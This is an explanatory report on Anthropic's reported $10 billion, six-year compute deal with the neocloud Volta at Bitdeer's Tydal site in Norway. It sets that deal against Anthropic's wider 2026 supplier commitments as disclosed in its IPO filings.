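# The Volta–Bitdeer Norway deal in Anthropic's 2026 compute supplier strategy

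## The Norway deal: who rents what from whom

Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company that makes Claude, rents computing capacity to build and run its models. During 2026 it rented from a growing number of suppliers. One of the newest is Volta, a London cloud company that two former executives of the investment firm Brookfield founded in January 2026. On 4 August, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay Volta $10 billion over six years for capacity in Tydal, a Norwegian municipality of 770 people near the Swedish border. Volta leases space there from Bitdeer, a bitcoin mining company, and intends to fill it with Nvidia machines that Anthropic will use remotely.

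The deal has two main contracts, and the second depends on the first. In the first, Volta rents space and electricity from Bitdeer for sixteen years. In the second, Anthropic rents working computers from Volta for six years. Bitdeer has published a good deal about the first contract. Much less is public about the second, and Anthropic's name comes from unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg.

### Compute, clouds and megawatts

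Compute is the industry's word for the specialised computing capacity that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. At Tydal, this capacity will come from GPUs in Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation of systems. GPUs are the type of chip on which Nvidia built its AI business.

Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, here Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They can pay for large numbers of GPUs from their own balance sheets, while AI labs often depend on whatever capacity the public clouds can spare, according to StorageReview's *Volta Comes Out of Stealth With a $10B AI Lab Partnership*. Neoclouds, such as Volta, CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda, give labs another source of capacity. They are newer, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and because they lack a hyperscaler's cash, they have to find outside money for each project. According to StorageReview,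 Volta finances compute as if it were infrastructure. It raises money against the payments a customer has contracted to make, much as investors fund a toll road because drivers will pay tolls for decades.

Under a colocation lease, the landlord provides data-centre space with power and cooling, and the tenant supplies the computers, including the GPUs. At Tydal, the tenant, Volta, also reimburses the landlord, Bitdeer, for electricity, so Volta bears any increase in the power price.

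The industry measures data centres in megawatts because the electricity supply limits how many chips a building can run. Volta gives Tydal's size as 133 megawatts and Bitdeer's lease is for 121, but both figures describe the same halls. Bitdeer's figure is IT power, the power available to the computers themselves. Volta's is gross power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. w.media's *Bitdeer signs US$ 4.7 billion lease agreement for AI data center* (2026) gives the completed site a power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of gross to IT power, of about 1.1, which matches 133 divided by 121. The 121 figure is the better indication of how much computing Anthropic is getting.

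The third figure, 180 megawatts, is the gross size of the whole planned site. In *I norska Tydal bygger Bitdeer AI-datacenter för 45 miljarder* (Stammler Jaliff, 2026), the site's chairman, Haakon Bryhni, compares it to about half the electricity consumption of the city of Trondheim. The figure includes 47 megawatts for two further halls that Bitdeer is developing for later use, which are not part of Volta's lease.

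### Bitdeer, Volta and Anthropic

The formal landlord is Tydal Data Center AS, a Norwegian company founded by the entrepreneurs Lars Naas and Haakon Bryhni. Its data centre has been running since 2021. Bitdeer bought the company in 2024, and Bryhni still chairs its board.

Bitdeer is based in Singapore and listed on Nasdaq. Its founder, Jihan Wu, earlier co-founded Bitmain, a large maker of bitcoin-mining hardware. Mining is still Bitdeer's main business. Of its $320.7 million in revenue for the third quarter of 2026, about $277 million came from mining with its own machines, either in its own buildings or in other companies' (Ward, 2026, *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens*). It lost $125.5 million that quarter.

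A miner in that position has one asset that AI companies badly want, which is sites that already have a large electricity supply. In its second-quarter report, Bitdeer (2026) listed 1,752 megawatts of such capacity in five countries and marked several of the mining sites for conversion to AI. Its chief financial officer, Michael Potter, called Tydal the "first large-scale proof point" for a strategy of leasing space to others. Bitdeer also runs a cloud business for which it supplies the GPUs itself. The roughly $2.9 billion of signed AI cloud orders it reported in the autumn belongs to that business and is separate from the value of the Tydal lease, though the two sums often appear side by side.

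The tenant is Volta Tydal AS, the Volta subsidiary that holds the lease. Its contract with Tydal Data Center AS covers all 121 IT megawatts and is worth about $4.7 billion to Bitdeer over the lease's sixteen years. Stammler Jaliff's headline gives this lease value as about 45 billion Norwegian kroner, but reads as if the building cost that much.

Volta worked out of public view until 4 August, when it announced its existence, its first funding rounds, a valuation of $2.4 billion and the Norwegian project. Its chief executive and co-founder is Ricard Boada. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) co-led the larger of the funding rounds. Its *Investing in Volta* explains the appeal: most young AI companies cannot offer the guarantees lenders want, so Volta arranges the credit support, equity and debt for each project on their behalf. As an investor, the firm has reason to describe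 Volta favourably, but the description fits Volta's role in Norway, where it owns neither the land nor the power supply and makes none of the hardware. Bitdeer provides the building, and Dell Technologies is to deliver the computer systems, which contain Nvidia chips. Volta provides the financing, brings the customer and runs the finished service.

Tydal is also Volta's first project, so Anthropic is relying on a supplier with no record of delivering anything of this kind. According to Verdict's *Volta secures AI lab partnership*, the company says it plans more than one gigawatt of near-term capacity across North America and Europe, starting with Norway.

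If Bloomberg's sources are right, Anthropic pays Volta $10 billion over six years, an average of about $1.7 billion a year, or a little under $14 million a year per IT megawatt. These rough averages assume that all of the capacity is available for the full six years and that the payments are level. Neither Volta nor Anthropic has published a payment schedule. Most of the price is for computers and the service around them. Volta's rent to Bitdeer for the building in Norway averages somewhat under $300 million a year, less than a fifth of what Anthropic would be paying. The rest has to cover the machines, electricity, staff, borrowing costs and whatever profit Volta makes.

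### What the parties have confirmed

Volta's launch release (2026) announced a "$10 Billion AI Lab Partnership" in its title but did not name the lab. According to Wowtale's *Volta Announces $10B AI Infrastructure Deal, Reportedly With Anthropic* (2026), Bloomberg reported the same day that the lab was Anthropic, citing people familiar with the matter, and that the deal would run for six years. As of 5 August, neither Volta nor Anthropic had publicly confirmed the customer's identity.

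The three facts that people usually quote together come from different sources. Volta itself gave the $10 billion figure, while Bloomberg reported the customer's identity and the length of the contract. Volta used the figure to describe a "partnership", a looser word than contract, and Andreessen Horowitz likewise wrote of a $10 billion partnership for a 133-megawatt deployment. Bloomberg reported the $10 billion as the price Anthropic will pay. That is the natural reading, since a partnership with a customer is normally worth what the customer pays, but neither company has said so explicitly.

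Bitdeer's side has not named the customer either. In its second-quarter report on 10 August, Bitdeer described the end customer as "a leading AI lab", and its law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, used the same phrase. In a 4 August release quoted by Stammler Jaliff, the Norwegian subsidiary called the customer an American AI laboratory. Potter spoke of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Anthropic is one of a few American labs with such models, so these descriptions are consistent with Bloomberg's report but don't prove it.

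Some people doubted from the start that the contract was serious. *Anthropic签署100亿美元挪威算力大单* (钟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, cites the writer Ed Zitron, who suggested that the contract might exist mainly to give Volta a better story for its investors and that nobody could know whether the parties would carry it out.

Before the August announcement, Bitdeer had disclosed that its Norwegian subsidiary had signed a colocation lease for the AI data centre at Tydal. It withheld the tenant's customer, the capacity, the length and the price. That first lease had not yet taken effect. TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Signs Conditional Lease for Norway AI Data Center Site* reported that it depended on conditions outside Bitdeer's control, including the other party completing certain arrangements with an outside customer and with suppliers. Bitdeer warned that these conditions might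 never be met, but it expected the lease to take effect within about a month and promised to give the details once it had.

This explains why some accounts date the lease to June, or describe it as conditional, while others date it to 4 August. They describe two stages of what is almost certainly the same lease. The publication of the terms in August also bears on Zitron's doubt, because Bitdeer had said it would publish them when the conditions were met. If Bitdeer kept its word, Volta had a completed agreement with its customer by then. Bitdeer could have let the same halls to someone else, so it had presumably looked at that agreement too, or at least at the credit support behind it.

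The parties may still not carry out the deal. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* that JPMorgan was still sounding out lenders for the $5 billion package in late August. Zitron's suggestion that the deal was little more than a way to help raise money is hard to reconcile with the lease. His more modest point, that nobody yet knows whether the deal will be carried out, was fair in August and remains fair until the machines are running.

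A smaller dispute concerns Volta's age. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts it at a week in the headline, *Six-month-old Volta strikes $10bn deal with Anthropic* (Young, 2026) at six months, and 钟 at seven. Volta was founded in January, so it was six or seven months old in early August, depending on the day. "Week-old" can only refer to its public launch, and even then it is off by a few days, since the launch and the article both date from 4 August. The article's text correctly says the start-up had "only just launched". The headline makes the deal sound more reckless than it was, though seven months is still very young for a company that has taken on a sixteen-year lease.

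### How far the building has come

On 30 March 2026 Bitdeer announced that it had hired DCI, a subsidiary of the Sparc Group, to design and build the Tydal data centre. The contract covered the full 180 megawatts, the design was to follow Nvidia's reference designs, and Bitdeer at that time expected to finish in December 2026, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Contracts DCI for 180 MW AI Data Center Development in Norway*.

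By the summer, Bitdeer had replaced that single date with three. Its table of sites as of 31 July, published with its second-quarter results, lists a first phase of 66.5 gross megawatts due to be ready for service in the fourth quarter of 2026, a second phase of the same size due in the first quarter of 2027, and the last 47 megawatts due in the second half of 2027. Volta has leased the first two phases, which total 133 megawatts.

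Compared with the March announcement, the December target now applies to a little over a third of the site and half of what Anthropic is reported to be renting. This is not clearly a delay, because Bitdeer changed the milestone it reports as well as the dates. In its first-quarter results, Bitdeer (2026) listed the timing of "energization", the point at which a site gets its power. The July table instead lists "Ready for Service time", which normally comes later. A contractor may also consider a building complete before a tenant can use it. These differences in definition may explain some of the shift, but it is harder for them to explain the change for the 47 megawatts outside Volta's lease, which moved by at least half a year.

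In the same table, Bitdeer lists all three phases at Tydal under the heading of online electrical capacity. The heading evidently refers to the supply of electricity to the site, not to whether the AI halls were already operating in July. The same list includes Bitdeer's site in Knoxville, Tennessee, with a ready date in the third quarter of 2027.

Reports from the autumn show no further change in the schedule for Volta's halls. On 20 October Stammler Jaliff described extensive building work under way on an 11.5-hectare industrial plot, and gave the end of 2026 for the first phase and the first quarter of 2027 for the second. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026) reproduced the highlights of the third-quarter results that Bitdeer published on 10 November. They listed the lease with the same length, value and 121 IT megawatts as in August. Neither account mentions a finished hall.

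Even if Bitdeer meets its dates, Anthropic will not have the full capacity at the end of December. The first phase works out at about 60 IT megawatts, and under a colocation lease, "ready for service" means that the tenant can move its computers into the hall. Volta must then install and test the Vera Rubin systems before it can rent them out. Some capacity could reach Anthropic around the turn of the year if installation overlaps with the end of construction. Under Bitdeer's timetable, the second half cannot arrive before 2027.

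## Anthropic's suppliers in 2026 and how firmly it is bound to each

Anthropic has signed contracts and leases worth about $900 billion, nearly all of them for computing. The reported Volta deal is a small part of that total. Anthropic is bound much more firmly to some suppliers than to others. It must pay Amazon at least $110 billion even if it needs less computing than that would buy, but from early 2027 it can end its deal with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, on three months' notice.

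Most of the detail comes from Anthropic's filings for its initial public offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, described the largest contracts but left their total blank. Anthropic filled in the total on 2 November and raised it on 10 November. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November. The regulator declared the registration effective the next day, according to the announcement of the share price (Anthropic, 2026). Investors can get the final prospectus from the underwriting banks, but the published accounts of the supplier contracts are based on the October filing and the November amendments.

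### Minimum, terminable and conditional commitments

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon set minimum commitments, and if Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay the difference, called a "true-up". For example, if it bought only $80 billion of computing under its $110 billion commitment to Amazon, it would still owe the other $30 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions in the contract.

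A terminable commitment is a contract that a party may end early, for example on 90 days' notice. Its headline value is the most the buyer could owe under the contract, but the buyer is certain to owe only what falls due before the earliest exit date. If the supplier can also end the contract early, it can take the capacity away.

A conditional commitment takes effect only if something else happens first, such as the supplier securing financing or a building. Until then, the buyer has a claim to future capacity but can't count on getting it. These contracts suit young cloud companies, which need a signed customer before they can borrow.

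One contract can combine these features. For instance, Anthropic owes Microsoft a minimum but may cancel the parts that Microsoft fails to deliver. Leases for chips or buildings don't fit neatly under any of the three headings, but once a lease starts, the tenant normally owes rent for the whole term, so a lease binds about as tightly as a minimum commitment.

The table sorts Anthropic's main contracts this way. Google designs the AI chips called TPUs, and Amazon designs those called Trainium. Broadcom, an American chip company, helps Google produce TPUs. The sizes include minimums, ceilings, estimates and press reports, so they cannot be meaningfully added together.

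| Supplier | Chips | Size | Term | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Minimum |
| Amazon | Trainium | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Minimum |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Minimum; Anthropic may cancel undelivered parts |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Terminable by either side on 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
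| Nscale | GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion; some 460 megawatts | Six years | Conditional on finance |
| Lambda | GPUs | $34.9 billion | Six years | Conditional on a site lease; terminable since Lambda missed a deadline |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | Not established | Not established | Conditional on price, finance and capacity terms |
| Broadcom-backed leases (Anthropic Direct) | TPU | About $35 billion of debt behind one group of leases | Five years for Broadcom's equipment leases | Lease |
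| Fluidstack (Anthropic Direct) | None; develops and runs data centres | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Google and others, later TPU capacity | TPU | Estimated $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Partly conditional; outside the published total |
| CoreWeave | GPUs | Reported $6.8 billion | Several years | Unknown |
| Volta | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Reported $10 billion; 121 IT megawatts | Six years, as reported | Unknown |

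### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Anthropic's firmest commitments are to the three hyperscalers. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, totals the minimums in the 2 November amendment at $276.2 billion, about 31% of everything Anthropic had signed. These minimums can be added together because they come from separate contracts with separate companies.

The Google contract dates from March 2026, and the two companies kept amending it through October. Anthropic put the minimum at about $114.5 billion in its original S-1. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that it was $121.3 billion a week later. The extra $6.8 billion probably reflects new purchases. According to 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 10 November that new commitments to Google and Microsoft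 over the previous month had added about $10 billion to its cloud spending up to 2033.

Press reports earlier in the year had put the Google deal much higher, at $200 billion over five years. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, does not treat the S-1 as a correction, because the two figures may not cover the same agreements. That caution seems right, since a minimum is less than the buyer expects to spend if all goes well, and this one leaves out Anthropic's second, later arrangement for TPUs.

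Under the later arrangement, several providers, including Google, are to deliver capacity between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic estimates that it will pay $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on how much capacity arrives, how Anthropic deploys it, what it costs and whether certain deployment conditions are met. Zinner notes that Anthropic describes this as capacity it has committed to buy but leaves the estimate out of its table of contractual commitments, so it isn't part of the $895.4 billion.

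The public announcement and the later filing are easier to match for Amazon. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The S-1 puts the contract's minimum at $110.0 billion through April 2036. Because the spending figure is a minimum and the capacity figure is a maximum, dividing one by the other wouldn't give a reliable price per gigawatt.

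Microsoft's contract is the smallest of the three, at $44.9 billion, and the oldest. The companies signed it in November 2025, though its term started only a year later. It binds Anthropic less tightly than the other two. Anthropic can leave the Google and Amazon contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. It can leave Microsoft's contract on the same grounds, and can also cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

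The exit could matter in practice. Sean writes that in late October Microsoft told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned, though it is unclear whether any of it was meant for Anthropic. Sean also writes that a cloud company earns revenue from even a minimum commitment only as it builds and delivers the capacity. Anthropic can't leave these contracts if its own demand is lower than expected, but it doesn't have to pay for capacity that a supplier fails to build.

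### SpaceX

The SpaceX deal grew faster than any of the others. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic took all the capacity at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. In *Anthropic's compute week*, sensemaker describes this capacity as more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs drawing over 300 megawatts. Two weeks later SpaceX published its share-offering document, which gave the price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and its sister site, Colossus II (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Bloomberg reported the total in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

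By October the ceiling had reached $120.5 billion. Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026, when the monthly bill would be about $3.1 billion, two and a half times the price in May. At that rate, a little over three months of payments to SpaceX would equal the reported value of the Volta contract.

Less than $25 billion of the $120.5 billion is certain to change hands. Each of the two agreements has an initial period during which neither company can cancel. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the first agreement could end by early April 2027 at the earliest, with notice given in January, and the second by the end of May, with notice given in March. The $25 billion limit assumes that Anthropic pays the full $3.1 billion for every month from October 2026 to May 2027. The true figure is lower, because the full capacity wasn't running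 in October and one agreement could end before the other.

In its May document, SpaceX wrote that either side could leave on 90 days' notice and did not mention an initial period. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX relied on the 90-day exit when it explained to the regulator in June why it had not filed the agreements. The companies may have introduced the initial periods when they enlarged the deal, or SpaceX may have left them out of a short description. Anthropic's October account is later and more detailed than SpaceX's.

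SpaceX could also use the machines itself. In the same May document, it described using its computing for its own AI applications, including training its Grok 5 model, and renting out selected capacity to others. If SpaceX decided it needed the chips, Anthropic would have about three months to replace the capacity behind its largest monthly bill. Under a minimum commitment, Anthropic has less flexibility, but the supplier can't withdraw on such short notice.

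### Nscale, Lambda and AMD

Anthropic's large conditional contracts are with neoclouds, and they look more like the Volta deal than like any of its deals with hyperscalers. Nscale, a British company, is to supply about 460 megawatts in West Virginia for six years, for about $45 billion. It filed for an IPO in September, soon after the deal (Deutscher, 2026, *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*).

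Nscale still had to raise the money when Anthropic amended its filing in November. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the contract obliges Nscale to make "best efforts" to obtain financing. Such a clause requires a serious attempt but doesn't guarantee that the financing will be obtained. Technology analyst Nick Patience wrote on 19 November that up to $44.6 billion depended on financing not yet secured.

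On a simple average, Nscale would charge about $16 million a year per megawatt, compared with a little under $14 million per IT megawatt for Volta at Tydal. The comparison is rough because it isn't clear whether Nscale's 460 megawatts are IT or gross, and because $44.6 billion is the most Anthropic would pay Nscale. Still, Volta's price doesn't look unusual for a six-year contract with a neocloud.

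Lambda's contract shows how a conditional commitment can go wrong. On 31 August a source told Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to pay Lambda $35 billion for capacity at a data centre in Nueces County, Texas (CNA, *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says*, 2026). A source told AFP that the term was six years (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*). Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that has moved into AI data centres, is developing the site. The deal has the same structure as Tydal, with Hut 8 in Bitdeer's place and Lambda in Volta's.

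In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic disclosed that $34.9 billion of its commitment to Lambda would end if Lambda didn't secure the lease for its facility. By 10 November, Lambda had missed a deadline and Anthropic had gained the right to cancel, but Anthropic said it had no current intention of doing so.

Accounts differ on what Lambda failed to do. 金融界 reported that it hadn't built the data centre on time, while Patience wrote that it missed a lease deadline. Patience's version fits the earlier condition better and is more plausible, since nobody would expect a company to finish a data centre of this size ten weeks after news of the deal. The difference matters because a lease can still be signed within days, while a half-built data centre might need another year.

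Anthropic's contract with Lambda lets it wait for the lease, use its right to cancel to negotiate better terms, or walk away. Having "no current intention" to cancel does not commit Anthropic to staying, so Lambda has to persuade its landlord and lenders while its customer is free to leave. If the Texas capacity never arrives, Anthropic saves $34.9 billion but has to find other machines to run Claude.

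Anthropic's arrangement with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, is at an earlier stage. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic's commitment depends on, among other things, "certain pricing, financing and other purchase and capacity terms". Since a purchase contract mostly sets price and quantity, this commitment is closer to a framework for buying AMD chips than to an order.

Anthropic added a general warning to the November amendment that some of its suppliers rely on outside finance or credit support to buy chips and build capacity. If that support becomes unavailable or more expensive, the capacity may come late, shrink, cost more or not arrive at all. The warning doesn't single out neoclouds, but it describes their situation much better than Google's.

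### Anthropic Direct

Through Anthropic Direct, its own leasing programme, Anthropic leases chips directly and puts them in dedicated data centres that partners operate on its behalf. Volta would sell these parts together as a finished service. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the first of these data centres opened in 2026.

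Under the programme, Anthropic also secures the building and its electricity early, because these take longest to arrange, and commits to the chips later, when it knows more about what it needs. It can leave the choice of hardware open because it uses four families of chips (Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and AMD's). In a contract like Volta's, by contrast, the customer chooses a particular generation of Nvidia machines at the outset.

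Anthropic names Fluidstack USA I Inc., a subsidiary of its partner Fluidstack, as a provider of data-centre development and operations. Although Fluidstack also runs a cloud business, as Volta does, its role under Anthropic Direct is to develop and run the sites. Anthropic leases the chips separately.

Many of those chip leases are with Broadcom and run for five years. Broadcom has also agreed to finance the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes that cover the rent and carry 9% compounding interest. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash as it accrues, which postpones the expense but makes it larger.

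Outside lenders finance some of the chips too. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up only to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists reported sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Broadcom was to cover some of the senior lenders' loss if the used chips sold for less than expected. A month later, Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, put the vehicle's debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion.

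Anthropic pays rent to the vehicle, which uses it to repay its lenders, so adding the rent to the vehicle's debt counts the same dollars twice. Broadcom's notes create a similar problem, because when Anthropic pays rent with a note, the new debt replaces the rent it owed. A filing can properly list all of these sums, but adding them together overstates the amount owed.

Anthropic is committed to buildings and power for much longer than to chips. Some of its dedicated power and data-centre agreements have initial terms of 20 years, with annual price increases. They include "take-or-pay" terms, under which the buyer pays for the agreed quantity even if it takes less. Some planned sites are to generate their own electricity from natural gas, and Anthropic would pay for the fuel, with no cap on the cost. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a US data-centre landlord's power contract.

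Anthropic can reconsider its choice of chips about every five years, but it will still be paying for some of the buildings and power stations in the 2040s. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment of its own in the first half of 2026, but by 30 June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

### CoreWeave and other smaller suppliers

CoreWeave, one of the larger neoclouds, announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic that press reports valued at $6.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found the deal in CoreWeave's press release but in none of the company's filings with the US regulator, so there is no public basis for judging how firm it is. According to sensemaker, Bloomberg reported in May that Akamai, better known for speeding up website delivery, has a $1.8 billion deal with Anthropic. The terms of that deal are equally unclear.

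Cape Fear Advisors also lists, among the suppliers' own records, a twenty-year lease at a Kentucky site belonging to TeraWulf, another company with roots in bitcoin mining. The site is to provide roughly 401 megawatts during 2027 and 2028, more than three times the size of Volta's part of Tydal. But a lease for space and power is a different purchase from a cloud service, so the price of one is a poor guide to a fair price for the other.

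### What the $895.4 billion includes

On 2 November Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, counting those in force on 30 September and those signed afterwards. Almost all of that is for computing and infrastructure, which includes chips, cloud services, data-centre space and electricity.

The 10 November amendment raised Anthropic's total compute commitments to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Patience still used the earlier total of roughly $895 billion on the day the shares began trading.

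The $5.5 billion increase is smaller than the $10 billion of new Google and Microsoft spending that 金融界 reported from the same amendment. Part of the $10 billion may already have been in the 2 November total, which included Google's $6.8 billion increase. Reductions elsewhere could also explain the difference. The Google and Microsoft minimums in the table come from the earlier amendment, so they could be a few billion dollars too low.

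Anthropic said that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total, just under a quarter, comes from arrangements with "either exercisable termination rights or contingent conditions prior to commencement". It gave a supplier's ability to secure finance, facilities or regulatory approval as examples of such conditions. The Nscale and Lambda contracts fit that description. If the $213.8 billion includes both contracts in full, they account for $79.5 billion of it, and more than $130 billion comes from other arrangements.

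The payment dates make SpaceX unlikely to account for the rest, although its ceiling of $120.5 billion would fill most of the gap. Of the $213.8 billion, Anthropic expected to pay only about $4.3 billion in the year to 30 September 2027. At the full rate, SpaceX's bill would be about $12.4 billion for June to September 2027 alone, the months after the earliest exit from both agreements. On the published schedule, the $213.8 billion therefore can't include the full SpaceX contract.

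The word "exercisable" may explain this. Neither company could yet give notice in November 2026, so Anthropic may have treated the SpaceX agreements as not terminable in this figure. Or it may have counted only the payments due before the earliest exit and left the rest of the $120.5 billion out of the total. The published figures don't show which it did. In the first case, well over a quarter of the total could still be cancelled, so the remainder after subtracting $213.8 billion from $895.4 billion would not all be guaranteed.

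Several older totals still in circulation measure different things. In late September, Reuters saw a confidential version of the prospectus in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, largely under contracts it couldn't cancel. KSL carried the report as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The $518 billion total covered fewer suppliers and an earlier date than the later total, so the difference of almost $400 billion doesn't measure new contracts signed in the five weeks between them.

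The October filing also showed that Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments on 30 June, besides the $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started. New and amended agreements after that date included about $245 billion of further minimum obligations. Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap, so they can't be added together. For example, the new minimum in an amended contract may include money already counted in the June figure.

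Fortune's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the wrong date for the $417 billion Anthropic had signed for. It gives the date as 31 December 2025, but the filing it covers lists about $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that hadn't started on that day. Together these come to about $105 billion at most, since they may overlap.

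Anthropic signed with Google in March 2026, with Amazon in April and with SpaceX in May. Of its four largest cloud contracts, only Microsoft's existed at the end of 2025, so the $417 billion is probably a sum of commitments that Anthropic described in October 2026, wrongly attached to the date of its last audited accounts. The headline figure of $567 billion seems to include the top estimate for the later TPU capacity, since it is exactly $150 billion higher. It may be a reasonable description of Anthropic's plans in October, but it gives the impression that most of the contracts were a year old when they were a few months old.

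### Where Volta fits

The reported $10 billion Volta contract equals about 1.1% of Anthropic's total commitments, using either the 2 November or the 10 November figure. It is less than a quarter the size of Nscale's contract but larger than CoreWeave's reported deal. Cancelling the Lambda contract would reduce Anthropic's commitments by more than three times the value of the Volta contract.

The 1.1% figure compares the size of the Volta contract with the total, but the contract may not be part of that total. Zinner, Cape Fear Advisors and Sean don't mention Volta among the contracts they describe from the filings. That doesn't prove that the filings never mention it, and Anthropic could have included the contract in the total without naming such a small supplier. The total covers commitments in force on 30 September, so it should include the August agreement if that agreement is binding.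 But nobody has shown that it does, and the kind of commitment Anthropic has made to Volta is unknown.

Lambda, another neocloud, had a customer but no lease, and its contract with Anthropic depended on getting one. At Tydal the lease came first, and when it took effect in August, Volta cleared the obstacle that had stopped Lambda. Volta was still looking for lenders, so it had not yet cleared Nscale's obstacle, which was financing.

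Volta relies on Anthropic's payments to raise money, and lenders would have little security if Anthropic could leave on 90 days' notice, as it can with SpaceX. The contract therefore most likely includes a minimum commitment for capacity that Volta delivers and lets Anthropic cancel if the machines come too late, roughly as Microsoft's contract does. This is an inference from how such projects raise money, and only the contract could confirm it.

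## Why Anthropic rents from so many suppliers

The reported Volta contract is small for Anthropic, yet it meant taking on a supplier with no record of delivery. Anthropic most likely did so because it was short of compute and was buying from almost anyone who could offer electricity and Nvidia chips by 2027. It also wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but that aim explains its mix of chips and its own leasing programme better than it explains the Volta contract.

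### Four kinds of diversification

Anthropic can diversify its compute supply in at least four ways, and a contract may help with some but not others. Renting from more companies protects Anthropic if one of them goes bankrupt or decides to keep its machines. Using more chip designs helps if one design is scarce, expensive or faulty. Using more sites limits the damage from a power cut, a fire or a planning dispute. Mixing long, firm contracts with ones that are easy to leave lets Anthropic adjust how much compute it buys as its demand changes.

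The Volta deal adds a company and a site. It doesn't add a chip design, since Anthropic already rents Nvidia machines from Microsoft and SpaceX. It also doesn't add a new contract length, since the Nscale and Lambda deals run for six years too. An extra order from Amazon could add several sites without adding a company.

The mix of contracts has a weak point in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors points out that either side can leave the SpaceX agreements before the capacity meant to replace them arrives, and that some of that capacity depends on suppliers borrowing against their contracts. Until it arrives, Anthropic benefits little from being able to leave easily.

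Anthropic chose to use several chip designs before it had most of its current suppliers. In October 2025, its *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* described a "diversified approach" built on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. The big neocloud contracts came in 2026, after Anthropic's revenue began growing much faster. Anthropic therefore probably had different reasons for using several chip designs and for renting from many suppliers.

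### The shortage of compute

Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. No supplier can build data centres at that pace. Anthropic's April 2026 agreement with Amazon was for up to 5 gigawatts, but Anthropic expected nearly 1 gigawatt before the end of the year, and the rest would take longer no matter how much it paid.

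In the same announcement, Anthropic admitted that its growth had put an "inevitable strain" on its infrastructure and had hurt reliability for individual and team subscribers, especially at peak hours. OpenAI's revenue chief had already told staff in an internal memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough compute, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's statement supports the substance of this criticism, though OpenAI, as a competitor, had every reason to make it.

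Claude also had frequent outages in early 2026, though these are weaker evidence of a shortage. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites Anthropic's status data, which show that Claude's programming interface was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April, equivalent to about 20 hours of disruption. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that the network-testing company Ookla analysed problem reports from American users of four AI services and counted 51 days of serious disruption in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of those days and ChatGPT for two.

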